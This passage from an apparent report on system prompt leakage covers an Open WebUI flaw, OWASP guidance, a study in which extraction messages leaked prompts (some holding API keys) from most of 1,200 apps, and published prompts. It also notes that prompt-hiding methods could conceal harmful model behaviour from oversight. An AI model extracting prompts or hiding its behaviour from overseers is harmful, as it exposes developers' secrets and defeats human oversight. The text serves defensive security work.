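These figures are counts of messages, and false alarms probably cluster in long conversations on one subject, so fewer than 134 people would be affected. But when the graph stage raises an alarm, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session, which is harsh on a customer with a complicated complaint. A developer could instead respond to the alarm with a milder measure, such as checking the replies more closely. Each false alarm would then use some computation, but the customer could continue the conversation.

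### Taking the value out of a leak

Some leaks bypass every filter on messages and replies. In July 2026, OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, described one in Open WebUI, a program for running chatbots. When an ordinary user logged in, the program sent their browser a list of available models that included the system prompts an administrator had written, so the user could get the prompts without asking the model anything.

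OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to plan for their system prompts to be disclosed. According to its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The danger comes from secrets the developer has put in the prompt, or from rules the developer relies on the model to enforce.

Credentials are the clearest example of information that should stay out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues sent publicly known extraction messages to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and judged that 1,064 of them leaked their prompts. They rarely had the true prompt to compare against, so they relied on developer confirmation or on consistent replies reviewed by two researchers. About 52 percent of the leaking applications had a secrecy instruction. Among the leaked prompts, 1.6 percent,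 or about 17, contained access secrets such as keys and private addresses. One popular travel planner had the key to its map service in the prompt. Ordinary software could have stored that key and added it to the model's route requests, so the key never had to be in the prompt.

OWASP gives similar advice about permissions. In its example, a bank's chatbot has a system prompt that limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer who gets the model to ignore it can exceed it. If the bank's own software rejects transfers over the limit, neither learning the figure nor manipulating the model helps the customer exceed it. When an assistant's tasks require different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several separate agents, each with only the permissions it needs.

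The bookshop could similarly have the software that issues credit first check whether the customer had bought that title from the shop. A leaked rule would then be much less useful to someone trying to cheat.

### Published prompts and the case for secrecy

Some developers have published their prompts. xAI has released Grok's, and Willison (2024) reported in August that Anthropic had begun publishing the prompts of its Claude chat products and had promised to keep them up to date. Publishing a prompt removes the reason to extract it and lets users check the text. Developers may not publish every version, however. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. Chats with web search use other, unpublished versions.

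Smaller developers can't easily follow the example of Anthropic and xAI, which own the models they write prompts for. A small company may rent the same model as its competitors and differ from them mainly in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues argue that the prompt is often worth more to such a business than the model, though they don't measure this. Yang and colleagues found that every leaked prompt in their study revealed enough of the application's logic for an outsider to reconstruct or clone its functions.

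Secrecy also protects rules that become less effective once people know them. About 0.8 percent of the leaks included a platform's own rules for recognising jailbreaks and prompt injection. Even OWASP, which does not consider the prompt a secret, says that internal decision rules should stay confidential. It adds that attackers can work out many of an application's restrictions just by using it, so secrecy may only delay them.

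Effective secrecy can also harm the public. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a developer could use their method to hide harmful behaviour from oversight. The same method could have hidden Grok's rule about Musk's opinions.

The bookshop could publish most of its prompt without loss, since the first four instructions are harmless and its software can check purchases. The exception is the condition that the customer must have objected twice, because no database can check whether an objection is sincere, and any customer who knows the condition can meet it. The shop would have to keep that line private, knowing that it may leak, or replace it with a rule that still works when everyone has read it.
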